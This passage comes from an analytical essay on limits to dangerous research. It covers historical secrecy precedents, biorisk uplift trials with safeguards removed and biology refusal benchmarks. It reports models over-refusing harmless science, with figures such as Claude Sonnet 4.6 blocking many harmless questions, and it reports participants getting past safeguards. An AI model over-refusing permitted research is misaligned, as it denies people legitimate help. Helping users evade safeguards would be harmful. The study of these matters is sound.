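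After the war, Congress replaced voluntary silence with criminal law. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* created a category called restricted data, which covered "all data" on making atomic weapons, producing fissionable material or using it for power, except what a new Atomic Energy Commission cleared for release. Disclosing such data with intent to injure the United States could carry the death penalty. The first draft would have left basic science free, but the final version controlled both basic science and technical information because, as Quist's *Security Classification of Information* explains, the drafters struggled to separate the two. Information that fits the definition is "born classified", meaning it is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even someone who has never worked for the government.

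In 1945, nine scientists at the University of Pennsylvania who had no access to bomb secrets worked out much of the bomb's physics from public sources and wrote a book about it. Wellerstein (2012) recounts in *A tale of openness and secrecy* that government reviewers could hardly ask for specific deletions without revealing which guesses were right. The scientists eventually dropped a section on one bomb design, and the book was out of date by the time it was published in late 1948. The design stayed classified until 1951, well after the Soviet Union had mastered it.

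In 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* refused to withhold an article on the hydrogen bomb, which its author had pieced together from readily available information. The government obtained a temporary order stopping publication, but the appeal judges were sceptical, and it dropped the case before they ruled. No court has settled whether the law can restrict private work of this kind.

### Cryptography

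In July 1977, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers received a letter from Joseph Meyer warning that its articles and conferences on encryption might break the law on arms exports. Meyer gave only a home address but worked for the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. A Senate committee found that he had acted alone (Wallerstein, 1982, *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*).

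The letter was aimed at work by Martin Hellman of Stanford University, who had helped invent the methods behind modern encryption. Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) reports that Hellman had earlier asked the NSA which topics to avoid, but its staff wouldn't say. A university lawyer advised him that publishing was legal, but warned that if a court disagreed, Stanford couldn't go to jail for him. That October, Hellman presented two students' papers for them at a conference because a tenured professor could better withstand a prosecution. The government took no action, and the threat did not keep any of the work from becoming public.

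The Patent Office had firmer legal powers. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee, applied for a patent on an encryption device in October 1977. Six months later, the office ordered him to keep the invention secret or face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. It didn't give a reason or an end date, or tell him how to appeal. After public protests, it cancelled the order in June 1978.

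The NSA also had some influence over research funding because the National Science Foundation let it comment on grant proposals. According to an internal NSA history, the agency approved a proposal by Ronald Rivest, who used the money to develop RSA, an encryption system that came to protect most internet traffic. The proposal was worded so generally that reviewers "did not spot the threat". An AI safety classifier that reads one vague request at a time can miss threats in the same way.

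The NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, tried to get a law restricting cryptography research, but it had no chance in Congress. A study group of academics and the NSA's lawyer considered compulsory review but rejected it, and in 1981 recommended a voluntary scheme. Authors would send papers to the NSA when they sent them to a journal, and the agency would explain, as far as it could, any changes it wanted. An author who disagreed could go to a five-member committee, with two members chosen by the NSA and three by the president's science adviser. Nobody had to take part or obey the result. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he feared that a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one.

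By 1982 the agency had handled about 46 papers and found a problem with only two, both of which it resolved with the authors. Wallerstein thought that cryptography was unusually easy to review. It had a few dozen researchers, fewer than 100 papers a year, few papers that caused concern, and a government agency that understood the subject. The scheme lasted about a decade and then, in Inman's words, "fell apart" as uses for encryption multiplied. (The NSA still makes such requests, and The New York Times reported that in 2026 it asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research.)

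A panel led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, looked at the wider problem in the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982). It recommended leaving university research unrestricted unless the technology met all of these conditions:

- It was developing quickly, with little time between basic science and application.
- It had direct military uses, or had both civilian and military uses and involved production techniques.
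- It would give the Soviet Union a significant military advantage in the near term.
- The United States was the only source, or any friendly country that also had it controlled it equally well.

Where research met all four conditions but didn't warrant classification, the panel would give the government 60 days to review a manuscript and ask for changes, but no power to order them. It doubted that the voluntary cryptography scheme would work in most other fields. The panel's last condition is hard for AI companies to meet, because users can often get the same help from rival or open-weight models.

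In September 1985, President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*. It covers federally funded fundamental research, defined as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. An agency that needs to control such research for national security must classify it, preferably before awarding the grant. Otherwise the government may not restrict the work or its publication, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes".

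Physics Today's *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted* welcomed the directive as something scientists had fought hard for. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy* pointed to a loophole in the directive and its covering memorandum. The exception for statutes is wide enough to include the export law that Meyer cited. The directive also binds only federal agencies, so it doesn't stop an AI company from refusing to explain published research.

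The government controlled encryption products more successfully than encryption research. Diffie and Landau (2000), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, explain that officials treated encryption as a weapon, so each export needed its own licence naming the customer. Under a 1992 deal, exporters could get quick approval for products with keys of up to 40 bits, which a personal computer could break in about a month. Each extra bit doubles the work, so the standard 56-bit key was about 65,000 (2¹⁶) times harder to break.

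Most large American computer companies made over half their sales abroad and didn't want to build two versions of each product, so export controls on encryption also weakened security inside the United States. The government relaxed the rules in stages and largely gave way to the industry in January 2000.

Inman later said that foreign governments and companies had adopted strong encryption more slowly than he had feared, which also limited the damage to intelligence. He had also come to worry about theft from poorly protected American computers, a danger that the NSA had overlooked and that its restrictions had made worse. He told Corrigan-Gibbs that if he faced the decision again, he would ask how quickly researchers could make good encryption available.

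### Influenza

In late 2011, laboratories led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin were waiting to publish papers on H5N1 bird flu. The laboratories had produced versions of the virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for people. In December, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts that advises the US government, recommended that *Nature* and *Science* publish the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work. The recommendation wasn't binding, but both journals delayed publication.

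The plan required a way to share the full papers with scientists who had a good reason to see them, and the government had none ready. The board changed its advice in March 2012 after considering revised manuscripts and new information about the risks and benefits. It voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's. Both appeared in full within about three months. The Dutch government had insisted that Fouchier get an export licence before sending his paper to the journal, so a second country could have blocked publication. Flu researchers also voluntarily paused this kind of experiment for about a year.

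The US government later restricted pathogen research through its funding. In October 2014 it paused new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. It lifted the pause in December 2017 and began reviewing such proposals case by case. In May 2025 a presidential order directed agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and replace the oversight policy issued a year earlier. Funding rules can stop an experiment before it produces results that might be censored, but they have little effect on laboratories with other sources of money.

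### Two early AI cases

In February 2019, OpenAI applied delayed publication to a language model, GPT-2. It released only a small version at first because it feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. By then, two graduate students had published their own copy. OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay gave researchers some time to study the model but couldn't have stopped anyone determined to build one.

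In 2022, Fabio Urbina and colleagues at a small drug-discovery company reported that they had set one of their models to look for toxic molecules instead of safe ones. In under six hours it proposed about 40,000, including known chemical weapons. The researchers made none of them and withheld details when they published. Readers still learned the general idea, which Bostrom calls an idea hazard. The group evidently thought the warning was worth that risk, and nobody outside it took part in the decision.

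### What the cases can show

These cases give some evidence about which institutions can win compliance, and for how long.

| Restriction | What it relied on | How long it held | Why it ended or weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Szilard's appeal, 1939 | Persuasion | A few weeks | One laboratory refused |
| Breit's committee, 1940 | Agreement of journal editors | About five years | Secret war work left it few papers to review |
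| Restricted data, 1946 | Criminal law | Still law, in amended form | Other countries made the same discoveries |
| Davida's secrecy order, 1978 | Patent law | About two months | Public protest |
| Voluntary cryptography review, 1981 | Agreement of authors | About a decade | Demand for encryption grew |
| Export controls on encryption | Licences for products | Until January 2000 | Pressure from industry |
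| H5N1 redaction, 2011 | Expert advice that journals followed | About three months | The board changed its advice |
| Pathogen funding pause, 2014 | Federal grants | About three years | Case-by-case review replaced it |
| Staged release of GPT-2, 2019 | The developer's control of its model | Nine months | The developer released it, after others had copied it |

Restrictions lasted longest where the people in charge controlled something scientists or companies couldn't easily do without, such as journals, grants or export markets. Formal legal power was neither necessary nor sufficient. Breit stopped almost all American publication on fission without it, while the Patent Office retreated within weeks despite its extensive powers. Wartime also made a large difference. Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit he would have opposed the scheme six months earlier. An AI company controls access to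 its own model, so it can enforce its rules more easily than most of these bodies, at least until a competitor offers similar help.

In these cases, secrecy eroded mostly because other people could make the same discoveries independently. Leaks played a smaller part, and occasionally an author didn't recognise that a result was sensitive. The evidence is skewed, though, because historians hear most about secrets that caused an argument or eventually came out.

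The cases provide much less evidence about whether restriction prevented disasters. The H5N1 papers have been public since 2012, and no known attack has used them. But if publication had created a 1% chance of such an attack each year, there would be an 87% chance of seeing none in 14 years (0.99¹⁴ ≈ 0.87). Even with a 5% annual chance, there would be about a 50% chance of seeing none. The absence of an attack therefore can't show that the board was right to change its mind. If the papers had been fully redacted, a decade without an attack couldn't have shown that redaction worked either.

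### How restricting help differs

When a journal withholds a paper, it keeps a new finding from everybody, so the value of withholding it depends mainly on how soon someone else will make the discovery. When an AI company restricts help, users can still read the scientific literature, but they lose explanation, troubleshooting or design work that would make it easier to apply. The value of this restriction depends on how much more a user could do with the assistant's help, which varies from one user to the next.

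Restricting AI help also requires far more decisions. Experts could read all 46 cryptography papers and discuss them with the authors. With a 0.5% rate of wrongful objections, they would probably have made no mistakes. The same error rate can block tens of thousands of harmless requests to an AI service, and no committee could discuss each of them. The Corson panel's doubts about extending the cryptography scheme apply much more strongly to AI.

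Unlike an editor, a company can answer one user and refuse another. Szilard similarly wanted to circulate manuscripts only among trusted laboratories, but Joliot's group reasonably doubted that the copies would stay there. The H5N1 plan ran into the same problem. With vetted access, a company can loosen safeguards for a particular laboratory and tighten them again later. It can't make anyone forget an answer, but it can stop giving new ones, whereas a journal can't take back a printed paper. This makes it more reasonable to experiment with restrictions on help than with censorship, although releasing an open-weight model is as permanent as publication.

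Export controls on encryption are the closest precedent, because they limited access to a working tool while the research behind it stayed public. The controls were effective for years, but they also left American users with weaker products because making separate versions for export cost too much. AI companies can avoid much of that expense by changing only the safeguards on a shared model, as Anthropic does with Fable and Mythos. A strict rule for the public then needn't weaken the version that a vetted vaccine laboratory uses. The laboratory still has to pass the vetting, which may be slow if export licences are a guide. Diffie and Landau report that these took weeks or months, often longer than businesses were willing to wait.

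People who lose an AI assistant's help have less protection than authors who face censorship. The US Constitution's guarantee of free speech restrains the government, but it gives nobody a right to a private company's help. Authors in the cryptography scheme could appeal to a committee or ignore the NSA. A withheld paper also still exists, so a journal can print it later with its original date, as Breit promised. If a student drops a project because a model won't help with it, there may be nothing to publish later and no sign that anything is missing. The Corson panel recommended that the government regularly record and count the restrictions it placed on research through contracts. Only the company that runs an AI model can count its refusals, because nobody else sees all the requests it turns away.

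## Experiments on whether AI help makes biological misuse easier

Researchers use uplift trials to measure how much AI help adds to a person's abilities. They give some people an AI model, leave others with only the internet, set everyone the same task and compare the results. In published trials, people with AI have done much better at written and computer-based biology tasks, but the largest trial in a physical laboratory found no significant difference in how many beginners finished the core work.

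### How an uplift trial works

The researchers assign people to the groups at random so neither starts with more skill on average. Both groups can search the internet, because the aim is to find out what the model adds to a search engine.

Researchers cannot ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they choose a proxy task, a safer activity that draws on some of the same skills. The task may be a written plan, a set of hard exam questions or laboratory work with harmless materials. Each leaves out part of what a real misuser would have to do.

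The people who score the work shouldn't know which participants had the model, since that could sway their marks. The participants themselves can't be blinded, because they know whether they have been using a chatbot, and this may affect how hard they try.

Researchers often switch off the model's safeguards to measure what someone could get from the model after evading them. With the safeguards on, a poor result could mean either that the model lacks the ability or that it refused.

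The results include both risk ratios and odds ratios. The risk ratio is p₁/p₀, where p₁ is the share of people who succeed with AI and p₀ is the share who succeed without it. The odds ratio is [p₁/(1 − p₁)] / [p₀/(1 − p₀)], which is further from 1. If success rises from 20% to 50%, the risk ratio is 2.5 but the odds ratio is 4. News reports can easily describe either one as "times better".

### The planning studies

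The early trials asked people to plan on paper. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), from the US research institute RAND, describes one such trial. About a dozen small teams spent up to seven weeks planning a hypothetical attack, some with a chatbot and some with only the internet. Expert graders found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were, but with so few teams, only a very large effect would have shown up.

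OpenAI published a bigger study the same month, January 2024. It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course, and gave half of each group access to GPT-4. On a 10-point scale, the average accuracy of answers was 0.88 points higher for biologists with GPT-4 than for those without it, and 0.25 points higher for students, but neither difference was statistically significant.

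The trial that most directly influenced restrictions took place in 2025, when Anthropic was deciding how to release Claude Opus 4. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. People with only the internet scored 25% on average. Those who also had Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, scored 63%, an uplift factor of 2.53. For the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, the factor was 1.70. Every participant still made critical errors, but Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports substantially fewer in plans written with the Claude 4 models.

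Anthropic had judged that a factor of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that a factor of 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's factor was 2.53, below the lower threshold, but the company decided this was too close to rule out the danger and, partly for this reason, turned on its stronger safeguards.

That decision was defensible, but the factor is imprecise. Anthropic gave each average a margin of 13 percentage points. If both averages were off by that much in opposite directions, which is unlikely, the factor could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3. The upper threshold of 5 also made little sense for this test, because the internet group scored 25% and even perfect plans would have produced a factor of only 4.

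An earlier experiment found no significant difference in 2023, and Anthropic attributes the contrast with its own results to better models. That is plausible, since the newer models were far more capable, but the studies also differed in their participants, time limits and marking schemes. The best evidence of improvement comes from Anthropic's own series, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released a few months before Opus 4, had a factor of 1.53 under the same updated rubric.

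Several companies added safeguards in 2025 as a precaution, according to the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), but few of them had run a trial with people. In July 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) credited only Anthropic, out of seven AI companies, with such a trial. (OpenAI's GPT-4 study apparently didn't count.)

### The laboratory trial with 153 novices

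Even with a good plan, laboratory work takes practical skill, or tacit knowledge, such as recognising by eye when cells are unhealthy. In 2024 Anthropic ran a pilot with eight people doing basic laboratory work and saw no sign of uplift from AI help. Everyone did surprisingly well, including those without AI, so the result reflected how easy the tasks were more than whether the model helped.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a far larger trial, with 153 participants recruited in the Boston area. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Between June and August 2025, they could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. Seventy-seven randomly chosen participants could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and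 OpenAI with the safety classifiers off, while the other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked.

Participants worked alone on tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a harmless virus common in gene therapy. The researchers stated the goal of each task but gave no instructions, and participants had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked.

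The researchers took unusual care to limit bias. They registered the main outcome publicly before the trial began and the analysis plan before they learned who was in which group. Two coordinators collected coded samples and mixed those from different groups together, so the staff who tested the samples couldn't tell which came from people with AI. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped pay for the work and had a seat on the advisory board, but it had no authority over the design.

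The main outcome was whether a person completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62; P = 0.759) |
| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (P = 0.059) |
| Growing cells, those who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 (P = 0.025) |

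Slightly fewer people finished with AI than without it, but the interval is wide, ranging from a large handicap to a 2.6-fold benefit, and includes the 2.53 from Anthropic's planning trial. It is wide because hardly anyone finished. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would succeed. With the low rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

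The secondary results lean towards a modest benefit from AI. People with AI had higher success rates in four of the five tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant across all participants. They also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. When the researchers divided the work into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Among participants who attended regularly, the advantage in growing cells was significant by the usual standard, but I would not rely on this result because it comes from a one-sided test, which looks only for a benefit, and is one of several comparisons.

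After the trial ended, the researchers combined all the tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62, and that the chance of any benefit is about 86%. If a 1.4-fold increase carried over to real misuse, it would raise the expected harm from each attempt by about 40%, which is not negligible. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 chatbots didn't turn beginners into competent virologists, but its evidence on whether they had a smaller effect is weak.

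Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, those with AI came to think it helped them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

### Novices at the computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), published in the same month, suggests the opposite. Novices worked on eight sets of biology problems at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without science backgrounds answered written questions, alternating between having AI models and having only the internet. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, did coding and design tasks either with AI models or with only the internet.

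With AI, the novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a large effect of roughly three and a half times. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. The scores are low partly because many questions required participants to pick every correct statement and no wrong ones.

Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. On a virology troubleshooting test, they scored 27.7%, against 22.2% for experts and 5.1% for novices without AI. On a test about working with human pathogens, they scored 41.3%, against 31.0% for experts and 10.4% for novices without AI. Experts did better on molecular biology methods, scoring 32.5% against 25.3% for novices with AI. However, the conditions favored the novices, because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI, while the novices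 had up to an hour and a half.

On most of the tests, the models did better alone than the novices did with their help. In molecular biology methods, models alone scored 49.2%, nearly twice as much as the novices using them. The novices evidently rejected good answers or asked poor questions, and Zhang and colleagues found that those who deferred more to the models tended to do better. The clearest exception was a general-knowledge test on which people with AI beat the best model, but a few participants had found some of the test's questions online.

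The novices with AI did no better than those without it on one long virology design exercise, scoring 53.4% against 58.2%. The researchers had given both groups the key scientific paper beforehand, and they suspect that much of the models' help on other tasks came from finding the right source. An error in the participants' instructions and some refusals by the models make the exercise's result less reliable.

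Unlike the laboratory trial, this study didn't provide models with their classifiers removed. Even so, about 90% of the participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards. This measure is weak because it relies on what people happened to mention in their written comments. It also covers only models from 2025 or earlier, so it can't show how well the much broader safeguards of 2026 work.

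### Why the results differ

The fact that only one of the studies involved physical work only partly explains why their results differed. Growing cells depends heavily on tacit skill, yet more than half of the beginners managed it without AI, and it was the task where AI seemed to help most. The participants struggled more with assembling DNA, which requires a lot of design work at a computer before the lab work starts. The models often gave them wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials for this task. Some of the failures in the laboratory therefore came from the models' mistakes about biology, which later models may not make.

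The scoring also differed. Exam scores were averaged across questions, while the laboratory trial's main outcome required success at every stage. Suppose AI raised the chance of passing each of five stages from 60% to 70%. The chance of passing all five would roughly double, from about 8% to about 17%, but both numbers are low enough that a trial of 150 people could easily miss the difference.

The two studies used much the same models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so newer models can't explain the gap. If anything, the laboratory participants had the better selection, since they received GPT-5 partway through.

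Skill at using the models may matter more. Hong and colleagues gave everyone a four-hour lesson, but 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work, and people who used the models more didn't do better at growing cells. Some participants in the computer-based study had experience testing language models. Knowledge of biology could matter too. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with basic university training may gain more than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and spot bad answers. Hong and colleagues found no such pattern, but everyone in their trial was close to a beginner.

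### The company tests behind the 2026 restrictions

In 2025 Anthropic was mainly concerned that people with basic training might make known weapons. By June 2026 it was also concerned that well-resourced expert teams might develop new ones, and this newer concern led to the broad biology restrictions on Claude Fable 5. The laboratory trial provides little evidence about this danger because it tested neither experts nor original research.

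Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes several tests with people. In expert red-teaming, specialists in biological and chemical defence tried to get dangerous help from a version without safeguards and rated its responses. They found it very good at mastering the literature and combining fields, but poor at producing new ideas. They also found that it gave over-optimistic plans and sometimes invented data. In another test, five teams of three, each with a biologist, an operations expert and a skilled AI user, developed catastrophic scenarios. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but every plan had critical gaps.

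Anthropic also ran a chemistry trial in which seven chemists used the model and three used only the internet. The chemists with the model did significantly better, but a comparison with only three people is very weak evidence.

A harmless exercise produced the result that worried Anthropic most. Six biologists with doctorates each worked with an AI expert for 16 hours on a plan to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease. Two of the three teams without a specialist beat all the specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

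If specialist knowledge made no difference, generalists would take the top two places out of six by chance one time in five. The result therefore fits Anthropic's reading that the model cancelled out the specialists' advantage, but the specialists may still have had an advantage that happened not to show. No team worked without the model, so the time saved is the graders' guess.

When Anthropic repeated the exercise for Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, with two specialist and three generalist teams, the specialists did slightly better, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two groups' submissions apart. In the red-teaming for the same model, biologists rated its uplift from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and simple searches) to 4 (insights comparable to a world-leading expert's). The median rating was 2, meaning that the model saved an expert meaningful time. No expert has yet given any of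 Anthropic's models a 4, and one chemist gave this one a 0.

Anthropic concluded in June that Mythos 5 fell short of the company's threshold for novel weapons, citing the model's weak ideas and poor strategic judgment, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought the model could probably speed up expert teams and improve their chances of success, so it restricted the public version's help with biology. The restrictions therefore rest on a few small exercises and specialists' opinions, without a controlled trial of the danger they address.

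Outsiders can check only part of this. Anthropic published the size of the exercises, summaries of the ratings, the model's weaknesses and, in September, the full rating scale. It didn't publish the scenarios or the plans. Anthropic had said in 2025 that, to avoid encouraging attempts, it withholds details of the threats it considers most important. That is a reasonable precaution, but it leaves the company to choose the tests, commission much of the grading and interpret the results for a product it sells.

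### The limits of automated tests

Companies also test models without human participants, which is much faster. Mythos 5 scored 56% on the virology troubleshooting test, where experts average 22%. But the 2025 models also beat experts on that test, and beginners who could use such models still mostly failed in the laboratory.

Many of these tests can no longer show whether a new model is more dangerous than earlier ones. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* finds that models have quickly approached perfect scores on most public multiple-choice tests of this kind. Scoring can also be unreliable. Anthropic plans to retire an automated DNA-design test because it may pass designs that wouldn't work and fail some that would.

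Tests that use more realistic tasks are slightly more informative. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents on tasks that combine biology and software, and leading agents match human experts. In one demonstration, an OpenAI model wrote instructions that a laboratory robot used to assemble DNA. If robots do more of the lab work, a beginner's lack of manual skill will matter less, and trials in which people do everything by hand will underestimate what AI makes possible.

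### What no trial has shown

None of these studies randomly assigned trained biologists to do laboratory work with or without AI. OpenAI's study of 50 biologists comes closest, but it used written tasks and a model from 2023. There is no good estimate of how much AI helps the expert teams that the 2026 restrictions are meant to stop.

The laboratory trial is also out of date. Hong and colleagues published about six months after their trial ended, and by the end of 2026 the models it tested were more than a year old. They warn against using their results as a worst case for newer systems. Reflection's more recent *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices wrote plans with either the company's new model, Beam, or an existing one, Kimi K3. Because both groups had AI, the company could hide from participants which model they were using. Reflection concluded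 that neither model gives novices material uplift, but the trial is weak evidence for this because the sample was small, one result was an outlier, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory.

No trial can reproduce a real attempt. The volunteers in the Boston trial had a working laboratory, a stock of materials and no need to hide. A real misuser would have to find a laboratory and materials and avoid detection, and AI might or might not help with that. The volunteers also had only eight weeks, while someone determined could keep going for years. These differences push in opposite directions, so it isn't clear whether the trial overstates or understates the danger.

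The trials measure what people can do with a model and without one, but none of them also compares a restricted model with an unrestricted one, which is the comparison that matters most for restrictions. A third group, using the model with the public version's safeguards, would show how much of the uplift the restrictions remove.

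## Tests of whether models block the right biology questions

Refusal benchmarks measure how often models answer dangerous requests and block harmless ones. Each is a fixed set of requests that experts have sorted into those a model should refuse and those it should answer. Three benchmarks for biology came out between May and July 2026. In all three, models vary greatly, and the Claude models that block dangerous requests most often also block many harmless ones. The results differ on how much ordinary research models block, largely because each team chose different examples of it.

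### Scoring two errors at once

A model can refuse every dangerous request simply by refusing everything, so a refusal rate means little on its own. Benchmarks therefore report one rate for dangerous requests and another for harmless ones. A common way to combine them is Youden's J:

J = (share of dangerous requests refused) − (share of harmless requests refused)

A perfect model has a J of 1, and a model that refuses everything or answers everything has a J of 0. J gives equal weight to refusing a safe question and answering a dangerous one. Hardly anyone would accept that for pandemic research, so it is safer to look at both error rates.

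Neither rate shows how often a product blocks its real users, because benchmark authors deliberately choose hard cases.

### BioTIER

The largest of the three benchmarks, *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), comes from SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation. It tested 52 models from 10 developers on 542 requests. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote the requests by hand, and each request needed consensus approval after three rounds of review.

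| Class | Requests | Who should get an answer | Typical subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | Nobody, apart from vetted safety testers | Obtaining the most dangerous pathogens |
| Biomedical dual-use research of concern | 149 | Verified researchers only | General methods for engineering and measuring viruses |
| Related Biology | 144 | Everyone | Immunology, genetics, how vaccines work |

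SecureBio worked out the classes with other biosecurity organisations, including RAND, and with experts at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Several AI companies helped pay for the benchmark, but the funders had no say in its content.

The researchers sent each request to each model 10 times. If the provider's system blocked a request, they counted it as a refusal. Otherwise, three other AI models voted on whether the reply contained what the user had asked for. A useful answer still counted as an answer if it came with warnings.

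| Model (first test) | Refused, out of requests it should refuse | Answered, out of questions it should answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4% | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.5% | 78.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 86–89% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 95–98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 98–100% |
| gpt-oss-120b (open-weight) | 47.1% | 98–100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 98–100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (open-weight) | 5.6% | 98–100% |

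Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the best of the 52 models at refusing dangerous requests but the worst at answering harmless ones. DeepSeek-V3.1 was the worst at refusing dangerous requests and, like many other permissive models, answered practically every harmless question.

The tradeoff isn't fixed, though. Claude Opus 4.8 refused almost as many dangerous requests as Opus 4.7 but refused 11–14% of the harmless ones, compared with 21% for Opus 4.7. Over 40% of the dangerous requests that the four strictest models still answered were about a single topic, which the researchers withheld for safety. Most of the 52 models answered every request about that topic.

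Newer models generally refuse more of the dangerous requests. Google's Gemini 2.5 models refused about 9–12% of them, while its Gemini 3 models refused about 45–54%. OpenAI's models refused 11–26% in the GPT-4 series and 47–73% in the GPT-5 series.

The same model's results can also change within weeks. When the researchers retested four models in July 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro had risen from 45.5% to 73.5%, while GPT-5.5 had fallen from 67.2% to 52.3% and Grok 4.20 from 80.2% to 68.0%. Claude Opus 4.8 did not change. Gemini's refusals now came almost entirely from a filter outside the model, and Gemini still answered nearly all the harmless questions. This is good evidence that a company can tighten a safeguard considerably without blocking more of the basic biology in this test.

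### What counts as a harmless question

SecureBio's summary for general readers, *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, says that only a minority of models block legitimate science and attributes this to misjudgments about borderline risk. That is accurate as a count of models, but it understates the problem for the strictest ones. Sonnet 4.6 refused the equivalent of about 34 of the 144 harmless questions. Only 60 of the 144 are on topics the researchers call close to the boundary, and the refusals clustered there. If all 34 were among those 60, the model refused more than half of them. The boundary questions include ordinary ones, such as how to tell antibodies produced by a vaccine from those produced by an infection.

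The harmless questions in BioTIER are also shorter and more conceptual than the dangerous ones, so they resemble a student's questions more than a laboratory's daily work. The refusal score counts the 149 requests meant for verified researchers as ones a model should decline, because the tests simulate an ordinary user. A model's score therefore rises when it refuses to help a virologist without vetted access with a standard method.

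*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026), a second benchmark, uses tasks closer to research. The researchers, who work for the company Applied Scientific Intelligence, wrote 47 protein-design tasks in three versions each. The wording stays nearly the same, but the target is a harmless human protein, a protein from a serious pathogen, or a toxin or other protein from the most tightly regulated organisms. Comparing the versions can show whether a model reacts to the biological risk or to the kind of task.

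The Claude models' refusals depended on both how dangerous the protein was and what the task was. All four models refused every task in the most dangerous group, but three also refused about a third of the tasks on harmless human proteins, and the fourth, Opus 4.7, refused 77% of them. Together, the four models refused 10% of requests to predict a human protein's structure and 84% of requests to design an enzyme from one. In a later test with partly different AI judges, Opus 4.8 refused 57% of the human-protein tasks, so both benchmarks suggest that Anthropic's safeguards became less intrusive between those two versions.

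RefusalBench also shows how much a score depends on how requests are labeled. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 17% of the dual-use tasks and 4% of the harmless ones, which gives a J of 0.13, close to useless. But Applied Scientific Intelligence's *RefusalBench* leaderboard calculates J with a separate set of 15 requests that have no legitimate purpose. Gemini refused 96% of those, so its J there is 0.92, close to perfect. One of the dual-use tasks is a request for a protein that binds tightly to a bacterial toxin, which could be the beginning of a treatment. Whether Gemini's low refusal rate on the dual-use tasks seems reckless or sensible depends on whether a model should refuse requests like that.

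The benchmarks contradict each other on Kimi K2.6, an open-weight Chinese model. Weidener and colleagues found that it refused 91.5% of the harmless tasks. Marshall and colleagues found that it answered at least 98% of their harmless questions and refused fewer than 30% of the dangerous ones. The two teams handled empty replies differently, which might explain part of the gap, but a gap that large is a reason not to trust either figure for Kimi without another test.

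### Agents doing longer tasks

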